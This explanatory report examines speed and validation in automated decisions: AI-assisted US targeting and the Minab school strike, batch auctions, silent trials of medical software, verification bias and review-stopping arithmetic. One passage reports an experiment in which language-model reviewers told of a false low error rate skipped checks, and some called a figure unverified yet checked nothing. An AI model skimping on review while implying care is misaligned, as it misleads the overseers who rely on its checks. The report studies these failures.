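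The journalist Katrina Manson says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, among them Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. Both figures, reported in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), are for targets processed rather than targets struck. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day, with more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours.

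The Pentagon says that commanders decide. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said AI helped his staff process information quickly while people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. At a hearing in Congress on 16 September, critics replied that a person's approval may not be enough to ensure control. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) describes their concern that targets may come faster than people can check them.

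If a proper check takes one hour of staff time, 1,000 targets a day need 125 people on eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 need 625. If the number of people stays at 125, each target gets only 12 minutes, even though a commander still approves every strike. Manson describes an army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the system had flagged each target. One soldier's experience doesn't show how often this happened, and nobody has published how many of the system's suggestions were wrong.

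Maven has changed a great deal since the available measurements were made. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven was correct less than 30 percent of the time. Those tests measured how well it recognised objects in images, but a target can be wrong even if the software identifies the building correctly.

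The clearest example of a wrong target is the elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two American missiles hit it on the first day of the war and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. No published finding establishes that AI selected the school or caused the strike. In March, Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare* cited a Financial Times report that it was unclear whether AI had played any part. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people.

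Later accounts point to a less direct role for AI. In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with outdated intelligence, cuts in civilian protection staff and too little time. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) carried the report. The officials spoke anonymously, and the Pentagon had not released its findings. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Pentagon leaders intended to withhold the findings until after the November elections at the earliest.

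The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as military. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. According to the officials cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they took the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound, much as some clinicians seem to have taken a withheld prediction for a negative result. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

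In another account, the failure lay with people who ignored warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored this for "expediency". The two accounts could both be true if the warnings appeared in one system and the misplaced trust was in another, but only the full investigation could show that. In both, haste contributed heavily to the failure. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes before this attack, and that nobody from the civilian protection teams reviewed the site.

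Iran's own speed explains little of this haste. A mobile missile launcher may move or fire within minutes, so attackers have to hit it quickly, but a building that has stood in the same place for years will still be there next week. Surprise may justify striking many military sites on the first day, but the officials attributed the shortage of time to the administration's order for an overwhelming assault. Planners would have lost little by putting off doubtful fixed sites for a few days, and they could have used the time to check the record against a recent photograph.

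A military may also overestimate what it gains by being faster. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. He made the point to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, nearly nine months into a war that the opening strikes had not ended. In the game, patience is stable when the damage from an error is at least 82 percent of the value of the prize. A player who overestimates the prize will therefore hurry in situations that call for patience, as will one who underestimates the damage from errors.

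Rivalry also speeds up the adoption of new systems. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption but point out that the department has not expanded its testing capacity to match. They argue that this could undermine adoption, because soldiers will stop using a system once they learn that it fails unpredictably.

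### Slowing everyone down together

A player who slows down alone in a race may lose it. One well-developed proposal for slowing all sides at once concerns stock exchanges. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, start from the rule that an exchange handles orders first come, first served. When news changes the price of a share, a firm that has offered to buy and sell it must withdraw its offer before other firms trade at the old price. If ten equally fast firms react, the firm that made the offer loses this race nine times out of ten. It covers these losses by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, which ordinary investors pay.

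If all ten firms competing for a trade buy faster connections, each has the same chance of getting it as before but has spent money. Budish and colleagues studied brief mismatches between the prices of a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that follow the same share index. The median mismatch lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed.

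"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" proposes that exchanges collect orders for an interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price. With that interval, a firm that is 0.1 milliseconds faster than its rivals gains from its speed only if news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds, or one time in a thousand. The rest of the time, every firm can react before the auction, so they have to compete on price.

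The same idea solves the two-player game if the interval is long enough for the slow player to finish. Suppose a referee opens both answers together and tosses a coin to decide who acts. If the penalty for an error is 60, a slow player gets 46 on average and a fast one 26, whatever the rival does. Taking time is therefore the better choice even for a player who doesn't trust the rival, which makes this rule much better than a promise to wait.

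An institution that wants to slow rivals down needs the power to make them all wait. A stock exchange can delay the orders it receives, but traders who profit from speed can trade elsewhere. Taiwan's stock exchange ran batch auctions for many years and replaced them with continuous trading in 2020. Scientific journals can't stop a rival from publishing, but they can make coming second less damaging. *PLOS Biology* announced in 2018 that it would not hold being second against a paper submitted within six months of a competing publication.

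Nuclear powers have no higher authority to enforce rules between them, so they have mostly tried to make waiting safer. A country whose submarines can survive a first strike can retaliate later, so it has less reason to launch on a warning. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, so that a test would be less likely to look like an attack. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for sharing warning data, but it never began work.

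War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* proposes that allied governments agree now which judgements in AI-assisted targeting must remain with people. Such an agreement could prevent allies from pushing one another to go faster, but it would not slow an opponent who had not signed it. In a real race, such as one to destroy a launcher before it fires, each side would still be under pressure to do fewer checks. A government doesn't need an agreement with its rival for fixed sites, because it loses little by requiring a recent image and a second analyst before every strike on one.

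## What should be known about an estimate before it may trigger action?

An organisation can learn how often a targeting system is wrong only through validation, which means comparing the system's estimates with trusted answers on cases like those it will face. Checking a proposed target against a recent image and with a second analyst can stop an individual wrong strike, but it doesn't measure the system's error rate.

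Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe in *The silent trial* how they validated software that reads ultrasound scans of infants' swollen kidneys. Some of these infants have a blockage and need surgery, but in most the swelling goes away by itself. Doctors usually scan all the infants every few months for several years, and some of the infants undergo painful tests. The software estimates which kidneys will need surgery, so that doctors can operate on those sooner and do fewer tests on the others.

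### Answers, cases and thresholds

Validation starts with choosing a trusted answer to compare the estimate with. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as blocked if the child eventually had surgery to relieve it. This answer can take months to arrive and depends on the surgeons' judgement, so an unnecessary operation would count as a correct prediction if the software had predicted it. The surgeons also must not see the prediction, because they might operate because of it and make it come true. Acting on a correct estimate can also make it look wrong. For example, if a sepsis alert leads to early antibiotics that prevent the illness, the alert looks like a false alarm.

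The cases should come from the place and time of intended use, and should include blurred scans and unusual patients. Kwong and colleagues developed their software on scans of which 11 percent showed a blocked kidney. The share was 26 percent in their first live trial and 11 percent in the second. In the second trial, the final version caught 97 percent of the blocked kidneys and wrongly flagged 46 percent of the others, so 20 percent of the scans it flagged showed a blocked kidney. With the same error rates, that figure would have been 43 percent if 26 percent of the kidneys had been blocked, as in the first trial.

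Both false alarms and misses have to be counted, because a system that flags every case never misses one. The threshold then depends on the base rate and the harm of each kind of error. By the cost-loss rule, flagging a case is right when the odds that it is real exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the odds must exceed 1 to 20. Before anyone looks at the scan, the odds are about 1 to 3 at a clinic with a base rate of 26 percent and 1 to 8.5 at a clinic with a base rate of 11 percent. The second clinic therefore needs evidence about three times as strong from a scan to justify a flag, and it would flag too many children if it copied the first clinic's threshold.

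Kwong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 90 percent of blocked kidneys, because the clinicians considered misses particularly harmful. That target doesn't account for how many false alarms a clinic can handle. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how the Duke Institute for Health Innovation also measures the number of alerts per shift, how long staff need to evaluate each one, and the consequences of each kind of error.

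### From old records to live use

Developers usually test a system first on *held-back data*, which are some of their own records set aside before training. Kwong and colleagues held back a random fifth of their 1,643 kidney scans. The software caught 92 percent of the blocked kidneys and correctly cleared 69 percent of the others, with an area under the curve of 0.90 (confidence interval 0.85 to 0.95). The interval accounts only for chance in which scans the researchers drew, not for changes in the clinic.

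They then ran a *silent trial*, in which a system assesses new cases as they arrive but the people treating the patients don't see its output. From August to December 2020, the software assessed 523 kidneys, of which 136 were blocked. It flagged all 523, including the 387 that were not blocked. Its area under the curve was 0.50, no better than chance. No child was harmed, because the doctors made their decisions without the software.

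The researchers first suspected a difference in the patients, since the children in the trial were 35 weeks old on average instead of 61. Adjusting for age and for the side of the kidney raised the area under the curve only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The software had been trained on JPEG images, but the new scans were PNG files. Saving the new scans as JPEGs before analysis raised the area under the curve to 0.85.

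Even then, the old threshold no longer suited the clinic. The software caught 98 percent of the blocked kidneys but correctly cleared only 32 percent of the others, producing about 263 false alarms instead of the roughly 120 that the original test implied. The researchers had also chosen the repair based on its results on these scans, so they needed new scans to test it fairly. They retrained the software on both sets and ran a second silent trial with 711 kidneys, in which the area under the curve was 0.91.

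A test at a new site, such as Michigan's test of the Epic sepsis model, uses another institution's records. Each kind of test can reveal errors that the previous kind would miss.

| Test | Cases | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back data | Part of the developer's own records | Software that has memorised its training cases | Changes in patients, equipment or habits |
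| New site | Another institution's records | Dependence on the first institution's patients and habits | Faults in the live supply of data |
| Silent trial | New cases as they arrive, with the output hidden | Faults in live use and recent changes | Whether acting on the output helps |

A silent trial can also expose a mistake in how developers chose their old cases. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a technical system for running such trials, gives the example of leaving out patients for reasons that only became known later. Live software can't leave these patients out, because it makes its prediction before anyone knows those reasons.

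Smaller drops than the one in Toronto can still matter. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested software that finds side effects of cancer immunotherapy in doctors' notes. Its F1 score for current side effects was 0.92 on old notes and 0.72 in a three-month silent trial on 884 new notes. The two scores cover slightly different sets of labels, so the real drop may be smaller. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* reports no drop, with an area under the curve of 0.76 on old records and 0.77 on new patients, though the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.87. A good result on old records may hold up in live use, but only a live test can show whether it does.

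Hospitals have little guidance on how to run these trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found large differences in how researchers conduct them and what they measure. Reporting results month by month is useful because an average over the whole period can hide a recent decline. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reported monthly results for 1,052 admissions over six months.

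A silent trial also delays any benefit the system would have brought, so it should last only as long as it takes to collect enough cases. Afterwards, researchers still have to find out whether acting on the output helps. If staff see an alert only when a patient's score is above a threshold, researchers can compare patients just above it with patients just below it, who are otherwise nearly alike.

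### What checking only the flagged cases leaves out

Once a system is in use, experts normally examine only the cases it flags. In the running example, they would check 1,080 flagged cases and find 90 real ones and 990 false alarms. They would not see the 10 real cases among the 8,920 that the machine cleared. If they judged the machine by the checked cases alone, it would appear to have caught every real case.

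Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* gives the example of the exercise stress test for heart disease. Patients who test positive usually then have their heart arteries examined by X-ray, while those who test negative usually don't unless something else points to disease. The article cites a review that found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for this disease.

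The remedy is to also check a random sample of the cleared cases. If experts check 892 of them, or one in ten, each miss they find represents about ten among all the cleared cases. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a standard method based on this idea. The method, developed by the statisticians Begg and Greenes, uses the checked cases to estimate how many real ones are among the unchecked.

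This works poorly when misses are rare. If 10 of the cleared cases are misses, the sample has a 35 percent chance of containing none of them, and the experts would then conclude that the machine catches 100 percent of real cases. It has a 39 percent chance of containing one, which would give the true figure of 90 percent, and a 19 percent chance of containing two, which would give 82 percent. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found in simulations that the standard corrections fail in this situation.

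If the machine gives scores, experts can estimate the number of misses more precisely with the same effort. Suppose 8 of the 10 misses are among the 920 cleared cases with scores just below the threshold. The experts could check half of these cases and one in twenty of the other 8,000, then count each miss found in the first group as two and each found in the second as twenty. This takes 860 checks instead of 892 and reduces the standard error of the estimate from about 9.5 misses to 6.8. The sampled cases should also be mixed, unlabeled, with the flagged ones, because experts may look less carefully at cases they know the machine cleared.

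The volunteers who checked the damage maps of Venezuela saw only flagged cells. Having them also check a random sample of unflagged cells in the same app would have given at least a rough idea of how much visible damage the maps had missed.

### How many checks are enough?

If a system is wrong in a share q of cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no error is (1 − q)^n. With q at 1 percent and n at 300, this is just under 5 percent. Someone who finds no errors in 300 checks can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. More generally, someone who finds no errors in n checks can say with the same confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. A hundred checks without an error are therefore compatible with an error rate of nearly 3 percent.

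A test that finds an error can still show that the error rate is below 1 percent, but it needs more checks, about 474 with one error and 630 with two. A system with a true error rate of 0.5 percent has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 checks without an error, so an organisation should plan for more than 300. It should also fix the number in advance, because if it restarts the count after every error, even a bad system will eventually pass 300 checks in a row.

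Showing that the miss rate is below 1 percent requires all 300 clean checks to be of real cases. If only 1 percent of cases are real, finding 300 real ones means going through about 30,000 cases. No single place has enough large earthquakes to do this in a practical time. At the rate implied by the Yibin catalogue, 300 earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more would take nearly 6,000 years to occur, so operators have to replay recordings from elsewhere or make a more modest claim.

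The same arithmetic limits what we can learn from a sample of cleared cases. If none of the 892 sampled cases is real, the machine could still have missed about 30 real cases among all 8,920 cleared cases. It would then have caught only 90 of 120 real cases, or 75 percent.

The checks must also be independent. The 75 blocked kidneys in the second silent trial came from only 28 children, many of whom had several scans. If the software misjudges one scan of a child's kidney, it will probably misjudge the next one too, so these 75 scans provide less evidence than 75 independent checks would.

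### When can reviewers stop checking?

How low the error rate must be before people can stop reviewing a machine's work depends on what an error costs. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a rule for someone who checks drafts written by AI. If a draft contains an error, the reviewer finds it after κ minutes on average. Repairing it then takes R minutes, while an error that slips through costs c minutes later. The chance of finding an existing error in the first minute is about 1/κ, so that minute of checking is worthwhile only if the error rate q satisfies

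q × (c − R)/κ > 1, or q > κ/(c − R).

With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, the threshold is 0.85 percent. By the 3/n rule, a reviewer must complete about 352 checks without finding an error before concluding that the error rate is below this threshold and stopping the checks.

When the error rate is above the threshold, the best checking time is κ times the logarithm of the ratio of the error rate to the threshold. A reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10 percent contain errors, and less than one minute if 1 percent do. A reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value loses the equivalent of up to 33 minutes a draft, including the effect of missed errors. One who believes it is ten times its true value loses about seven, so a reviewer who has to guess should guess high.

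Lijo also ran an experiment with language model sessions as the reviewers. Each session received a short brief with nine figures from the accounts of three companies, and could look up the correct figures one at a time. Under the instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 600. A wrong figure actually appeared in 30 percent of the briefs.

| What the instructions gave as the error rate | Reviews with no lookup | Briefs that went out with a wrong figure |
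|---|---|---|
| 30 percent, the true rate | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| 3 percent | 29 of 40 | 22.5% |

Given the 3 percent figure, skipping the check was defensible. A full check took 27 minutes, while skipping it carried an expected loss of 0.03 × 600, or 18 minutes. A single lookup would have been slightly better than either. The harm came mainly from the 3 percent figure being false. Relying on it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but let through errors that wasted 135.

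The result doesn't directly show how people would behave. It comes from a single model whose instructions spelled out the costs, in a paper by one independent researcher. But companies already use language models to check other models' work, and including an unmeasured error rate in the checking model's instructions could be enough to make it skip the review.

The model that wrote the ordinary drafts, without planted errors, made no mistakes in 140 briefs. If the briefs were independent, its error rate was below about 2.1 percent, and the full check was not worth running. However, the 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of company accounts. In the worst case, they count as only 20 independent checks, and the error rate could be as high as 14 percent.

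### Acting before validation is complete

During a flood or an epidemic, there may not be time for hundreds of checks. The organisation can still act on an unvalidated estimate if it limits the harm a wrong estimate could cause.

An organisation acting on an automated estimate should begin with steps it can undo, such as sending inspectors, hiring lorries or holding a payment for a day. It should leave demolitions, penalties and strikes until someone has confirmed the estimate.

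The organisation should also publish a range based on past errors instead of a single figure. If it has records of 19 comparable events, it can divide the final figure by the first estimate for each one. Provided the next event resembles them, there is a 90 percent chance (18/20) that its ratio will fall between the smallest and largest of the 19. If the ratios ran from 0.8 to 2.5 (invented numbers), a first estimate of $6.7 billion, like UNDP's for Venezuela, would become a range of $5.4 billion to $16.8 billion. This is much less precise than the $4.7 billion to $8.7 billion that UNDP published, but it would have included the World Bank's later figure for buildings. An agency without a record of past errors can't calculate such a range.

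The estimate should carry the label "provisional" and a time at which it lapses unless an expert confirms it. If experts examine an alarm and don't confirm it, it is less likely to be real. Suppose an alarm has a 30 percent chance of being real, action is justified above 20 percent, and experts normally confirm half of all real alarms within four hours. If they haven't confirmed this one by then, its probability has fallen to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.70), or 18 percent, and the action should end. This reasoning holds only if experts are examining the case, because an alarm still waiting in a queue would be unconfirmed whether or not it was real.

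Letting an estimate lapse unless an official confirms it in time also puts the burden of proof on the organisation. Under this rule, the unanswered suspicions of fraud in Michigan would have expired unless an official had confirmed them.

A correction has to reach everyone who received the estimate, so the sender needs a list of recipients, and each recipient has to pass the correction on. If nine out of ten people do so at each step, the correction reaches only 73 percent of those at the end of a three-step chain. An organisation can avoid much of this problem by keeping the estimate in one place and circulating a link instead of copies.

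The evidence on whether labels work is indirect but discouraging. In a third group of Lijo's reviews, the instructions were to treat the 3 percent figure as unverified. In 26 of the 40, the model described the figure as unverified but checked nothing, and 17.5 percent of the briefs still went out with a wrong figure. Similarly, clinicians in the experiment on withheld predictions ticked a box about what a missing prediction meant but seem to have misread it anyway. Lijo cites a study of AI code review in which removing misleading information restored error detection, but warning about it did not. If people respond in the same way, an agency should leave out a figure it doesn't trust instead of publishing it with a caution.

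Corrections work better, but not completely. In the experiment with the warehouse fire, they were more effective when they included another explanation, so a correction should say what is true as well as what was false. "The earthquake was a 4.7 and no further action is needed" is more useful than "the alert for a 7.7 is withdrawn". None of these experiments tested an official figure that people had to act on within hours, so an agency that relies on labels and corrections should test them on its own recipients.

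### What European law requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight in the European Union's AI Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Nobody can properly understand the limitations of a system whose error rate is unknown, so the duty is hard to meet without validation.

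The case of the clinicians who ticked the box suggests that awareness of automation bias may not achieve much by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on AI providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border control.

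Under the amendment the European Union adopted in 2026, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes.
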